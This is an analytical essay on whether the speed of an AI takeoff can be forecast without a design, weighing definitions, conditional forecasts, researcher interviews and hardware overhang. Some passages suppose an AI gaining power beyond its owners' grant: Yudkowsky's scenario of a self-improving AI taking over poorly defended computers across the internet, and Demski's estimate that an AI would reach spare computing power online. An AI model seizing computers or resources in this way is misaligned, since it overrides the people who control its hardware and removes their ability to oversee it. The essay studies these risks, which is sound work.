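# Can the speed of an AI takeoff be predicted before the AI is built?

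## What a hard takeoff is and what predicting one would mean

An AI "takeoff" is the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person or group of people. Estimates of its length range from minutes to centuries, and people also disagree about whether anybody could predict how long it would take.

That second disagreement usually starts when somebody claims that an AI which reached human level on a Monday would be vastly superhuman by the weekend, and somebody else asks which AI, and on which computers. If the AI fills a whole data centre and needs weeks of training to test each change to itself, not much will happen by the weekend. If it runs on a laptop and can rent a data centre, a great deal might. Several AI researchers gave interviewers this kind of reply in 2011 and 2012. They thought the speed of a takeoff depends on the particular machine and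 its hardware, so there is nothing to predict until somebody specifies the machine. Whether they were right depends a good deal on what "takeoff", "design" and "predict" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

### Self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea behind fast takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

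This argument implies that machines would keep getting better, but not how fast. To get a speed from it, one would have to add how long each round of design takes, how much better each new machine is, and what it costs to build and run. In an early discussion that took cost into account, Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, then teaching the machine its own construction and asking it for "a far more economical and larger machine". The sceptics' reply rests on ignorance of how later machines would be designed, which Good himself conceded. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he asked of the later ones, which machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

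Two terms have grown out of Good's argument. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, including cases where people still do almost all of the work, cases where the AI builds a new system instead of editing its own files, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of gains makes the next come faster. Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace of AI research and the pace then stays doubled. That is a large change and counts as recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, but it is not an explosion. If the first round instead takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months, an explosion is under way, at least for as long as the rounds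 keep getting shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

As of late 2026, AI does a growing share of AI research under human direction, including writing code for new systems and running experiments to improve them. Laboratories have begun to publish figures for that share. Ord reports that the leading companies increasingly talk about having AI do more of the work of building its successor.

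### Hard and soft, by which clock?

*Re: Transhumanist Definitions*, a glossary Eliezer Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list in December 2001, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes "hours or weeks rather than months or decades" (Yudkowsky, 2001). Yudkowsky, who has long argued for fast takeoff, gave three reasons for expecting AI to produce a hard takeoff. Two concern hardware: AI could quickly absorb enormous amounts of computing power, and its processors would run at 2 billion steps a second, compared with about 200 for neurons. The third is that it could rewrite its own source code.

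In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) drew the line in a similar place. In his account, a soft takeoff takes years, and people may not even agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and arrives without obvious precursors, like an avalanche. The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI Takeoff*, last edited in December 2024, says a hard takeoff can take "minutes, days, or months". It therefore counts a rise over months as hard, which the 2001 definition did not. These definitions all describe a hard takeoff as a rise too fast for people to react to, which in most current usage means hours to months. A soft takeoff is the same rise over years or decades. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom as dividing takeoffs into three speeds: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow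 (decades or centuries).

All of these definitions measure the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and neither is easy to pinpoint. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, calls both terms "very slippery". She also notes that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind, which makes their predicted takeoff longer without changing what they think will happen.

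Other measures are meant to avoid this problem. Tom Davidson's economic model in the *Takeoff speeds report* counts the years from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. This count starts long before human level, so it will nearly always give a longer takeoff than Bostrom's measure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. For comparison, an economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology (batteries, materials, spacecraft and so on) by how many years it would have taken at the old human pace.

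In an invented history, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2036. World output doubles between 2032 and 2036. Then, in the spring of 2036, the best systems go from human level to vastly superhuman in ten weeks. This is a hard takeoff if measured by the time from human level to superintelligence. Davidson's measure gives six years, which is a soft takeoff. Christiano's also gives a slow takeoff, as long as output had not already doubled within a single year. Someone who predicted a hard takeoff and someone who predicted a soft one could therefore agree on every fact and both claim to have been right.

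The mismatch can also run the other way. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but has little effect on the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative. Economic output then rises sharply, so a technologically slow takeoff is economically fast. In Cotra's "fast" scenario, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries of invention arrive in months, weeks or days. Most people outside the AI companies would not see the rapid improvement in AI while it was happening.

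A commenter under Raemon's *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024) seems right to say that "hard" and "soft" distinguish only two cases, and that it is better to name a start, an end and a length of time. The commenter measures from when senior officials realise what is coming to when the first AI systems capable of taking over appear. Better definitions would not end all the disagreement, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, traces some of the disagreement about advanced AI to definitions, but also finds people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, who reach very different conclusions.

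### Design, implementation and resources

The sceptic asks both "which AI" and "which computers", and answering each requires different information. A design is the specification of an AI system's architecture, its training method, and the computation it needs to learn and to run. It does not specify the implementation, meaning the actual code, how well that code suits the chips, and how the work is divided among them. It also does not specify the resources, meaning how many chips are available, for how long, and who is willing to pay for them.

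A program that needs 10²¹ arithmetic operations will take 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, on a laptop that performs 10¹² operations a second. In a data centre that performs 10¹⁸ a second, it will take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The number of operations is a property of the program as implemented, but the running time also depends on the machine. So if the program's job is one round of self-improvement, we can't say how fast the AI improves itself without specifying the machine it runs on.

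The example is slightly simplified, because it assumes that the work divides neatly among the processors. If each step needs the result of the step before, most of the data centre sits idle and the advantage shrinks. A system's design largely determines how much it gains from extra hardware, so it is better to think of a design as setting a curve of time against hardware than as setting a single speed. Even someone with a complete blueprint would need to know how much hardware the owners will use.

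Yudkowsky (2008) makes much the same point in *Hard Takeoff*, while arguing that a hard takeoff is likely. He imagines an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned will take another fifty years. It then gets more hardware by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or renting a bigger cluster, while its algorithm at first stays the same. Extra hardware would do little for a crude algorithm; Yudkowsky would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to encode common sense by hand, even on a computer the size of the Moon. For a more sophisticated algorithm, he guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve ten times faster. If so, the fifty years would become five, and later improvements would shorten the wait further by speeding up the process itself.

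This supports the sceptic, because the same AI stagnates on one set of machines and might improve explosively on another. It also shows a limit of the sceptic's position as people usually state it, because even a finished design would not have been enough to predict this takeoff. The timing depends on when the other machines are stolen or rented.

The starting point of a takeoff also depends on whether we count the resources a system uses. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, compares two agents that are equally able to achieve their goals, though one needs far more computation and time. They adopt Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as the power to steer outcomes divided by the resources used, so the agent that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. A system that matches a good researcher's answers but needs a warehouse of chips and a month for each one is human-level if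 we judge only its answers, but well below that if we also count resources.

### Four things "predictable" can mean

The most demanding kind of prediction gives a date or a duration. "Hours or weeks" is a duration. Good gave a date. Vinge quotes him in *Technological Singularity* as holding it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did. The advantage of such a forecast is that events can show it to be wrong. When people say that takeoff speed is unpredictable, they generally mean that this kind of forecast can't be made.

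One can instead give a probability distribution over many possible durations. A simple version gives the probability that takeoff will be faster than some threshold and the probability that it will be slower. In a reply under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a writer who is evidently Christiano recalls having given 30% to a fast takeoff on his output measure and raises the figure to 40–50%, with most of that on cases close to the threshold and less than 10% on a much more abrupt kind of jump. Forecasters who don't know the AI's design can still give such probabilities, but they have reason to make the distribution wide. The probabilities are hard to check because the world will have at most one first takeoff, and a single event cannot show whether 40% was a good estimate.

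A conditional forecast has the form "if these quantities have these values, takeoff lasts this long". The same reply contains a neat one. Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and hold human output fixed at 1. Let AI output be *a*, and let it multiply by *g* every year. Total output doubles within a year when

1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), that is, when *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

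If AI output triples each year (*g* = 3), the one-year doubling begins when *a* reaches 1, and the total goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier *a* was 1/81, so the total had already grown from about 1 to 2 over those four years. With even slight growth in human output, it had more than doubled, and takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when *a* is 1/8. The four years before it added only about an eighth to the economy, so takeoff counts as fast. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is roughly threefold annual growth in AI output.

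This calculation relies on a growth rate that somebody could try to measure, not on the AI's design. But the rate may change. According to the reply itself, people and AI are likely to produce more together than the simple sum allows, which would slow takeoff. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as the assumption it is conditional on. Sarma and colleagues still recommend conditional forecasts because they let decision-makers ask how the path would change under different investments or policies.

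The weakest sense of "predictable" is ruling some speeds out. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gives up on any mathematics that would "predict quantitatively the trajectory", because there will be too many bottlenecks, windfalls and sudden insights. But he maintains that self-improvement will either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for a hard takeoff. He argues that an intermediate pace, on a timescale comfortable for people, would require a law of diminishing returns that happened to be exactly right. A commenter called Phil objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot justify allowing an hour or a day while excluding six months. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth is a different problem from predicting where the asteroid will go.

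The answer's logic is fair, since one can call a narrow target unlikely without knowing the path. But it assumes that human timescales are a narrow target, and another comment in the thread gives a reason to doubt that. People will do all of the work on the AI at first, possibly for years, and even afterwards the AI will depend for a time on the human economy for its parts, so its progress will start out on the human timescale. Even if Yudkowsky is right to exclude human timescales, a takeoff could still last an hour or a week, or never happen.

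## The argument that speed cannot be known before a design exists

Yudkowsky's comparison with an asteroid is an attempt to rule out certain speeds while knowing almost nothing about the AI. Some sceptics would not allow him even that. Their reason turns up in interviews, essays and forum threads, usually in a sentence or two on the way to some other point, and no paper seems to serve as the standard statement of it. Pieced together from those scattered remarks, the argument runs:

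1. The speed of a takeoff depends on how much computation each improvement costs, how much each improvement helps with the next, and what resources are at hand.
2. The cost of an improvement, and its help with the next, depend on the AI's design and implementation.
3. No such design exists yet.
4. So nobody can assess the speed now.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came closest to stating this whole argument. In a 2011 interview he said that self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible". He said that even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power, and that "we just don't know". Answering a different question, about making AI safe, he said that people did not yet agree on what intelligence is or how a human-level AI would work. He thought abstract analysis would be very shaky without "a concrete and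 grounded understanding of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the broad abilities of a person). Because only the first answer was about speed, combining the two is also a reconstruction.

### What AI researchers said in the interviews

Legg was replying to Alexander Kruel, who emailed researchers a set of questions about AI risk and published the answers on the forum LessWrong under the username XiXiDu. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) dates the interviews to 2011–2013 and reproduces the later wording of the questions. One question asked for the probability that a human-level AI would modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, within days and within five years. A note in Legg's version added that the AI thinks at human speed and has a very fast internet connection. The question didn't specify the AI's design or hardware, so each researcher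 had to imagine these or decline to answer.

The time limits can also fail to separate hard takeoffs from soft ones. A three-month takeoff is hard and a four-year takeoff is soft, but both exceed the limit of days and fall within the limit of five years.

Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, gave Kruel the most useful answer because he gave separate estimates for an AI with fixed processing power and one that gains more. For fixed processing power, he put the probability very near zero for all three time limits. He reasoned that intelligence combines processing power with knowledge. The AI would keep gaining knowledge, but its processing power would eventually limit it, and self-modification would not remove that limit. It might become superhuman within five years, though not massively so. If the AI copies itself or otherwise gains more processing power, he put the probability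 at 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI gains the extra processing power. Since the case without it adds almost nothing, the overall probability of a massively superhuman AI within five years is about 0.9*p*. Demski did not give a value for *p*, but elsewhere in the interview he gave a 90% chance that an AI would work out how to reach spare computing power on the internet, and a 10% chance that it would be autonomous, in the sense of having long-term goals. If we take *p* to be 0.9, the result is 81%. If only an autonomous AI would look for more computers, and its owners never bought it any, *p* is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the result is 8%. Both results use Demski's view of how self-improvement works, and they differ tenfold only because of how likely the AI is to get more hardware.

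Demski therefore agrees with the sceptics that resources matter a great deal, but he does not conclude that nobody can assess the speed. He assessed it himself without a design, and his estimate of "very near zero" is confident. It is also open to challenge, because an AI that found a way to do the same thinking with a hundredth of the computation would be in much the same position as one that had acquired a hundred times as many processors. Whether such savings can be found is the main issue in disputes about a software intelligence explosion, meaning one driven by better algorithms alone on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and Demski's one sentence about self-modification doesn't settle it.

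He also pointed out that "human-level" could mean the level of a child or an adult. His figures assume an adult. A system that started at a child's level, he said, might need another 20 years of training, so a takeoff of days could take two decades instead.

Other researchers based their answers on different factors. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on machine ethics, said the answer depended entirely on when the process starts, because the date determines the price of computing. In 1970 all the world's computers together might just have been able to run one human-equivalent program, which would have been far from able to make itself superhuman. In 2050, he thought, that step would probably be trivial. Kevin Korb, who had taught machine learning at Monash University, based his answer on the design. He gave roughly 0% if people reached human-level AI by copying the brain from nanoscale recordings,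 and said that otherwise the speed was hard to guess. Monica Anderson, the founder of an AI company, gave 0.00%, because a system that does not understand a problem, she argued, has nothing to reason about. Another researcher was nearly certain, provided the AI's builders had not used "dumb techniques".

These answers cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, but that doesn't prove the question has no answer, because the researchers were partly answering different questions. Hall had a date in mind, while Korb was thinking of a method of construction. If they had all assumed the same machine and hardware, their answers would probably have been closer. The gap between 0.00% and near certainty might have remained, because it seems to come from different views of what intelligence is. We also can't tell from a handful of emailed replies how common any of these views was among AI researchers.

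### What the premises support

Takeoff speed clearly depends on how much effort improvements take, how much they help with later ones, and what resources are available. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum essay, illustrates this with a simple model in which an AI's intelligence grows like money in a bank account. A single constant, the rate of return, sets how long each doubling takes. The constant depends partly on hardware, since an AI on hardware twice as fast should find improvements about twice as fast. The model does not give the constant's value, so the doubling time could be minutes or years. Still, anyone who accepts that speed depends on these factors can make a conditional forecast before a design exists, because they know which quantities to ask about.

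"Resources" also has to cover more than computers. Hall remarked in his interview that much of scientific research consists of experiments and data-gathering, and that more intelligence does little to relieve that bottleneck. If a self-improving AI needs such experiments, for instance to develop better chips, they will slow it to some extent whatever its design, which counts against the view that design alone determines the speed.

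Costs and gains surely depend on the design to some extent. But the argument is strong only if they depend on it so heavily that feasible designs would differ enormously in speed, which is an empirical claim. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson suggests a way to study a similar claim. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, vary how much work they put into each, and compare the performance. Hanson, who used to do AI research, had the impression that good systems were good mostly because people had worked hard on them, and that architecture mattered less than the published papers implied. He did not claim to know whether a better architecture typically improves performance by 1%, 10%, a factor of two or a factor of 100.

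Experiments on systems that people can already build could measure how much performance on a task varies between architectures. If the difference is 10%, a forecaster could largely ignore the architecture of the first human-level AI. If it is a factor of 100, the sceptics are right to care about architecture. The experiments would not be conclusive, because performance on a task is different from speed of self-improvement, and the architectures people think of testing may be unlike the ones that matter later.

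In 2011 there was clearly no design for a fully self-improving AI. By late 2026 this is less clear, because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, though under human direction. Whether they count as early versions of that design depends on how closely the first fully self-improving AI will resemble them. But even without a design, people in 2011 knew roughly what computing cost, how fast the price was falling, and that the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

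"Nobody can assess the speed" can mean that no precise forecast is possible, or that no informative forecast is possible. The weaker claim follows fairly easily from the premises, because nobody can say that takeoff will last eleven weeks if the speed depends even partly on a design that nobody has. The stronger claim needs a further premise that sceptics rarely state, which is that the designs people might build differ so much in speed, and we know so little about which ones they will build, that we have no reason to favour any duration over any other.

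Suppose there are two kinds of design. With one kind, the chance of a takeoff within a year is 80%, and with the other it is 5%. Somebody who thinks the two equally likely should put the overall chance at

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%.

Somebody who thinks the slower kind nine times as likely should put it at 12.5%. Both have a forecast, though neither knows the design.

A sceptic can fairly answer that all these inputs are invented, so the 42.5% is falsely precise and there is good reason to distrust it. But measurements of how much existing systems gain from extra computing power, or of how much each generation improves on the last, could plausibly improve the estimate.

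Yudkowsky, the sceptics' usual opponent, accepts something like the weaker claim but disputes the stronger one. In *Hard Takeoff* he gave up on predicting a quantitative trajectory, but he also wrote a long paper on the growth rates to expect from an intelligence explosion. One section of that paper is headed "What We Want to Know versus What We Can Probably Figure Out", and the closing section presents the subject as an open problem.

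### Ignorance does not favour a slow takeoff

This argument doesn't support the claim that takeoff will probably be slow, only that nobody knows it will be fast. If we can't assess the speed, we have no grounds for predicting either ten days or ten years. Legg's answer was consistent with this, since it allowed for both "very fast" and "impossible".

Spreading the probability evenly doesn't solve the problem either, because there is more than one way to do it. Suppose we know only that a takeoff will last between an hour and 50 years. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it lasts less than one year is 2%. If every tenfold stretch is equally likely (one hour to ten hours, ten hours to a hundred, and so on), the chance is about 70%. Not knowing the design gives us no reason to prefer either method. Anyone who derives a slow takeoff from ignorance has probably assumed it in choosing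 how to spread the probability.

A sceptic can have other reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. Hanson, for example, expects AI to advance in many small steps because most innovation has done so. But he makes this forecast without a design, so a sceptic who relies on it cannot also claim that informative forecasts require one.

### Limits that hold for every design

The stronger claim relies on a pattern of inference that fails elsewhere: nobody has designed the thing, so nobody can say anything about how it will perform. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that there is a limit on how much work any heat engine can get from a given amount of heat, and that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T*ₕ and gives off waste heat at *T*꜀ can turn at most the fraction

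1 − *T*꜀/*T*ₕ

of that heat into work. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the most it can manage is half. We don't need to know whether the engine runs on steam or petrol, or whether it has pistons or a turbine. The limit applied in advance to engines that nobody would design for another century.

This example helps the forecaster less than it seems to. Carnot's limit is only an upper bound, and the early steam engines fell far below it, turning roughly 1% of their heat into work. The limit also applies to efficiency rather than speed, and an engine working exactly at it would have to run infinitely slowly. Finally, Carnot was writing more than a century after the first practical steam engines, so he had working machines to think about. The sceptics say that forecasters of self-improving AI have no such machines.

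Some limits in computer science apply even to programs that nobody has written. Any program that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time needs, in the worst case, at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons for *n* items, or about 18.5 million for a list of a million. No AI, however intelligent, could write a program of this type with a lower worst case. But it could write one that sorts numbers by their digits, and the limit would not apply. Limits like these cover every design of a certain kind, but a self-improving AI might switch to a different kind.

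Whether self-improvement has a limit of this sort is disputed. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) called Good's vision "quite plausible". A forum post of the same title lists the bottlenecks that the article considers and dismisses, including investment, experiments, hardware and the complexity of software. The post objects that the article discusses software much too briefly, and it appeals to computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work problems require.

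Improving an AI may involve problems whose difficulty rises exponentially with their size. If a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, then giving the AI a thousand times as much computing power raises the largest *n* it can handle by only about ten. This could produce Legg's "diminishing returns", which would slow a takeoff on any design. But mathematicians have not proved that the best-known problems suspected of being this hard really are. Problems that are very hard in the worst case are also often easy in the cases that come up in practice, or easy to solve approximately. Nobody seems to have found a limit on self-improvement that is both well established and tight enough to distinguish a takeoff of weeks from one of decades. The sceptics' stronger claim remains unproved, though Carnot's example doesn't refute it.

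### Waiting for a design

Hanson told AI Impacts that, when it comes to solving actual problems with AI, "it's really hard to do much before you actually have concrete systems". Engineers do analyse hypothetical failures, such as a burst pipe or a broken strut in a nuclear plant, but Hanson said they need "a pretty concrete design" to do it. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He was talking about preventing harm, but one can make a similar argument about forecasting speed, since nobody can work through the steps by which an unspecified system would improve itself.

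Hanson thinks it would make sense to start work now if AI could arrive suddenly, fully formed and beyond anyone's influence, because people could only act beforehand. If the average wait were two centuries but AI could arrive all at once in any year, the chance for next year alone would be half a percent, which he calls "pretty high". He advises waiting because he thinks this scenario is unlikely, though not impossible, so his advice depends on a view about the speed of takeoff. Someone who believes that nobody can know the speed before a design exists could not use his argument, because they could not tell whether a sudden arrival is unlikely.

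Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, faced the same difficulty. In a 2010 essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, he wrote that a hard takeoff was possible but that he could not estimate the odds with high confidence. He proposed building early systems first, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers. Researchers would experiment on these systems and work towards a theory of how such systems think and behave. Humanity would then decide whether to build an AI capable of a hard takeoff, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Most of his case concerns the ethics of AI systems, but such a theory would presumably also help us predict speed.

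The plan works only if the early systems do not take off while people are studying them. Goertzel knew that his opponents feared this, and replied that a hard takeoff was very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent person, and that the path to that point would be fairly gradual. He may well be right, but he is making a judgement about takeoff before anyone has collected the evidence that the plan is supposed to provide.

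In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) writes that we can't know much about what the first true AGI systems will be like, and so can't say anything especially confident about their risks. In the same section, he predicts that the gap between a human-level machine and a world-transforming "Singularity" will be well under the 16 years forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity). This prediction is hard to reconcile with his first claim unless he means only that we lack precise knowledge, not that informative forecasts are impossible.

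### Why one design would not be enough

Another problem with waiting for a design is that by the time an AI is vastly superhuman, it will probably no longer be the AI that people designed. In a takeoff, each AI builds its successor, and a blueprint of the first does not describe the rest. People who recommend waiting rarely discuss this problem. Goertzel comes close to it when he agrees that the path of a self-improving superhuman AI will usually be very hard to predict. He also suggests that, if powerful AIs competed, the winners might be those willing to create successors very different from themselves. Good had already admitted that he could not guess what principles the later machines would use.

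Suppose engineers establish that the first human-level AI needs exactly one year to build its successor. If each later round takes half as long as the last, all the rounds together will take at most two years, however many there are. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the limit is ten years. If the rounds don't get shorter at all, 20 of them will take 20 years. Even if the engineers know everything about the first design, they can't tell whether the takeoff will last two years, ten or twenty.

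The sceptics' premises apply to every round of the takeoff. The length of the second round depends on the second design, which does not exist until the first AI produces it, and the same is true of each later round. If speed cannot be known without a design, it will stay unknowable until the takeoff is nearly over, even after the first design exists. Successive designs may instead have enough in common for us to extrapolate from the early ones to the later ones. But then the sceptics have to explain why extrapolation can start only with the first human-level AI, since AI systems already come in generations, and we can measure what each one costs and how much it improves on the last.

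Sceptics can reasonably reply that people did most of the work on the existing generations, so the trend could steepen or flatten once AI takes over. The first human-level design would also show things that no earlier system can, such as how much computation human-level performance requires. And if the takeoff consists mostly of running that first design on more hardware, as in Demski's second answer, there may be few later designs to account for. A blueprint would then narrow the range of plausible speeds, perhaps by a lot. How much it narrows the range depends on how soon later designs depart from it, which we may not be able to learn from the blueprint.

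People would also need this evidence most in a fast takeoff, when more of the takeoff would be over before they could use it. If each round takes a year, forecasters can use the first two to revise their predictions before the third is over, but if each takes a day, most of the takeoff could be finished before they have analysed the first.

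## Computing power needed and computing power available

A forecaster who knew everything about a data centre still couldn't tell how many copies of the first human-level AI it could run, because that also depends on how much computing power each copy needs. Suppose the data centre performs 10²¹ operations a second. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second to think at human speed, the data centre can run a million copies, all of which could immediately start researching a successor. If one copy needs 10²⁰, the data centre can run only ten, and its owners would need 100,000 such data centres to run a million.

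In a hardware overhang, more computing power already exists than the first human-level system needs, so the owners can scale the system up at once. They could run ten thousand copies at a hundred times human speed, if the work inside each copy divides well among the chips, or they could try a bigger version. Without an overhang, they have to wait until factories make more chips or somebody finds a way to do the same thinking with less computation. Demski's estimates depended mostly on whether the AI could get more processing power.

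### Training and running

Training a system takes a certain total number of operations, done once, while running it takes a certain number every second for as long as it runs. If training takes 10²⁸ operations, the data centre above will finish in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Training occupies the whole data centre during that time, but afterwards all of it can run copies of the system. A developer can therefore use every available chip for training and still have a large overhang when training ends.

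The size of that overhang is easy to work out. Say that training takes as much computation as running one copy for *k* years, and that the training lasted *T* years. The cluster that did the training can then run

*k*/*T*

copies at human speed.

Estimates of *k* differ enormously. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, puts *k* at about 20, because raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much of the brain's computation as a year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with the writer Holden Karnofsky's estimate of "several hundred million", which he thinks comes from extrapolating language models. After three months of training, the hardware used could run 80 copies if *k* is 20, or 1.2 billion if *k* is 300 million. Byrnes had no good explanation for the gap, beyond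 saying that algorithms differ.

The sceptics' stronger claim holds only if designs differ by about this much. If each estimate is roughly right for the kind of system it describes, two developers could each train a human-level AI on all their hardware, and one would end up with 15 million times as many AI workers as the other.

A developer can also use some of the overhang early. A model with less training can sometimes match a better one by using more computation on each answer. A developer with enough computing power to run a billion copies could use a thousand times as much on each answer and still run a million copies. This might make human-level work possible sooner, but it would leave a smaller overhang when that work began.

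### If software comes last

*Implications of a software-limited singularity*, by Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010), begins with an argument by several AI researchers: processing power will soon be cheap enough to match the brain, the software will follow within two decades or so, and human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. Critics usually dispute the step from hardware to software. Shulman and Sandberg asked how fast a takeoff would be if the critics were right.

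Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) reports that better hardware had made a real difference in chess, computer vision and text processing, but that in many fields the link between hardware and AI progress was weak. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. One explanation is that AI depends on rare insights, which don't come faster when more people and chips are available.

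If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the first human-level AI will probably run on about the largest machine that researchers can afford, leaving little computing power for extra copies. The early part of the takeoff can then go only about as fast as hardware grows. If software is the last requirement, hardware will have kept improving while researchers looked for the right idea. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years and the idea comes 20 years after an affordable machine could have run it. That is ten doublings, so the money that would once have paid for one copy now pays for 1,024. Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early, gradual takeoff and pessimists a late, sharp one. He finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

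This conclusion is a conditional forecast that depends only on the order in which the ingredients arrive, not on the AI's design. But it has several problems.

The prediction of a gradual takeoff doesn't account for the difference between training an AI and running it. A developer with barely enough computing power to train the first human-level AI may still be able to run millions of copies, if *k* is large. Those copies may then find more efficient software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson stress in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that such improvements need not wait for new factories. Whether the copies would find them fast enough to make the takeoff sudden depends on the returns to software research.

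Research may be too hard to divide for many copies of an AI to produce a sharp takeoff by numbers alone. Sandberg gives this difficulty as part of the reason software progress is slow, and says that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 working for ten. If so, a million copies of a human-level AI won't do in a day what a thousand people do in three years. Running the AI faster would help more than adding copies. Salamon (2011) points out that software, unlike a brain, can run faster on faster hardware, and that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may already be good enough to run AI at far more than human speed when the software arrives. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a human researcher would still have to wait a month for the results of a month-long experiment.

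A late but smooth takeoff also seems more coherent than Sandberg suggests. His scenario for a sharp takeoff requires the software to stay disappointing for a long time and then suddenly work. If it improves in pieces, each partial success gives companies a reason to use more of the existing hardware, and there may be no large stock left idle when the last piece arrives. AI has developed more like this since 2010, with companies buying vast numbers of chips to train and run systems that are useful but still fall short of people in some respects.

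### A full data centre or a gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, but that an algorithm resembling the one in the human cortex eventually will. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and the plan for the whole brain fits in a rather small genome. Yet this one design, unmodified, was enough for people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple, very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. Most people who forecast AI progress in 2026 are thinking of large models trained on the biggest clusters developers can assemble, rather than such an algorithm.

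Byrnes estimates the computing power needed to run the algorithm from the number of signals in the brain. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. Byrnes started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which gives a range of 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal, and he takes 1. He also thinks that programmers who understood the algorithm could write it directly for silicon and reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100 compared with simulating neurons. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ operations a second as a very conservative upper limit. A high-end gaming card of early 2023 performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

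When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The data centre with 10²¹ operations a second could run ten million copies if Byrnes's figure is right and about 3,300 if the Metaculus one is. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were picturing something like a bigger language model, which might pass Metaculus's fairly easy test by brute force, whereas he was picturing an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Both figures assume some improvement after the first human-level system. Metaculus asked how much computing power would be needed five years after the first demonstration, and Byrnes allows about three years of improvement after people learn how to build such an AI. Neither figure can therefore be used to calculate the overhang on the first day, which depends on how inefficient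 the first version is.

The estimate is weaker on memory. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit on a 16-gigabyte card. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and in 2024 Byrnes said he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes. He kept his main estimate, which gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer of early 2023 would be enough. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, thought training would take around 1,000 cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

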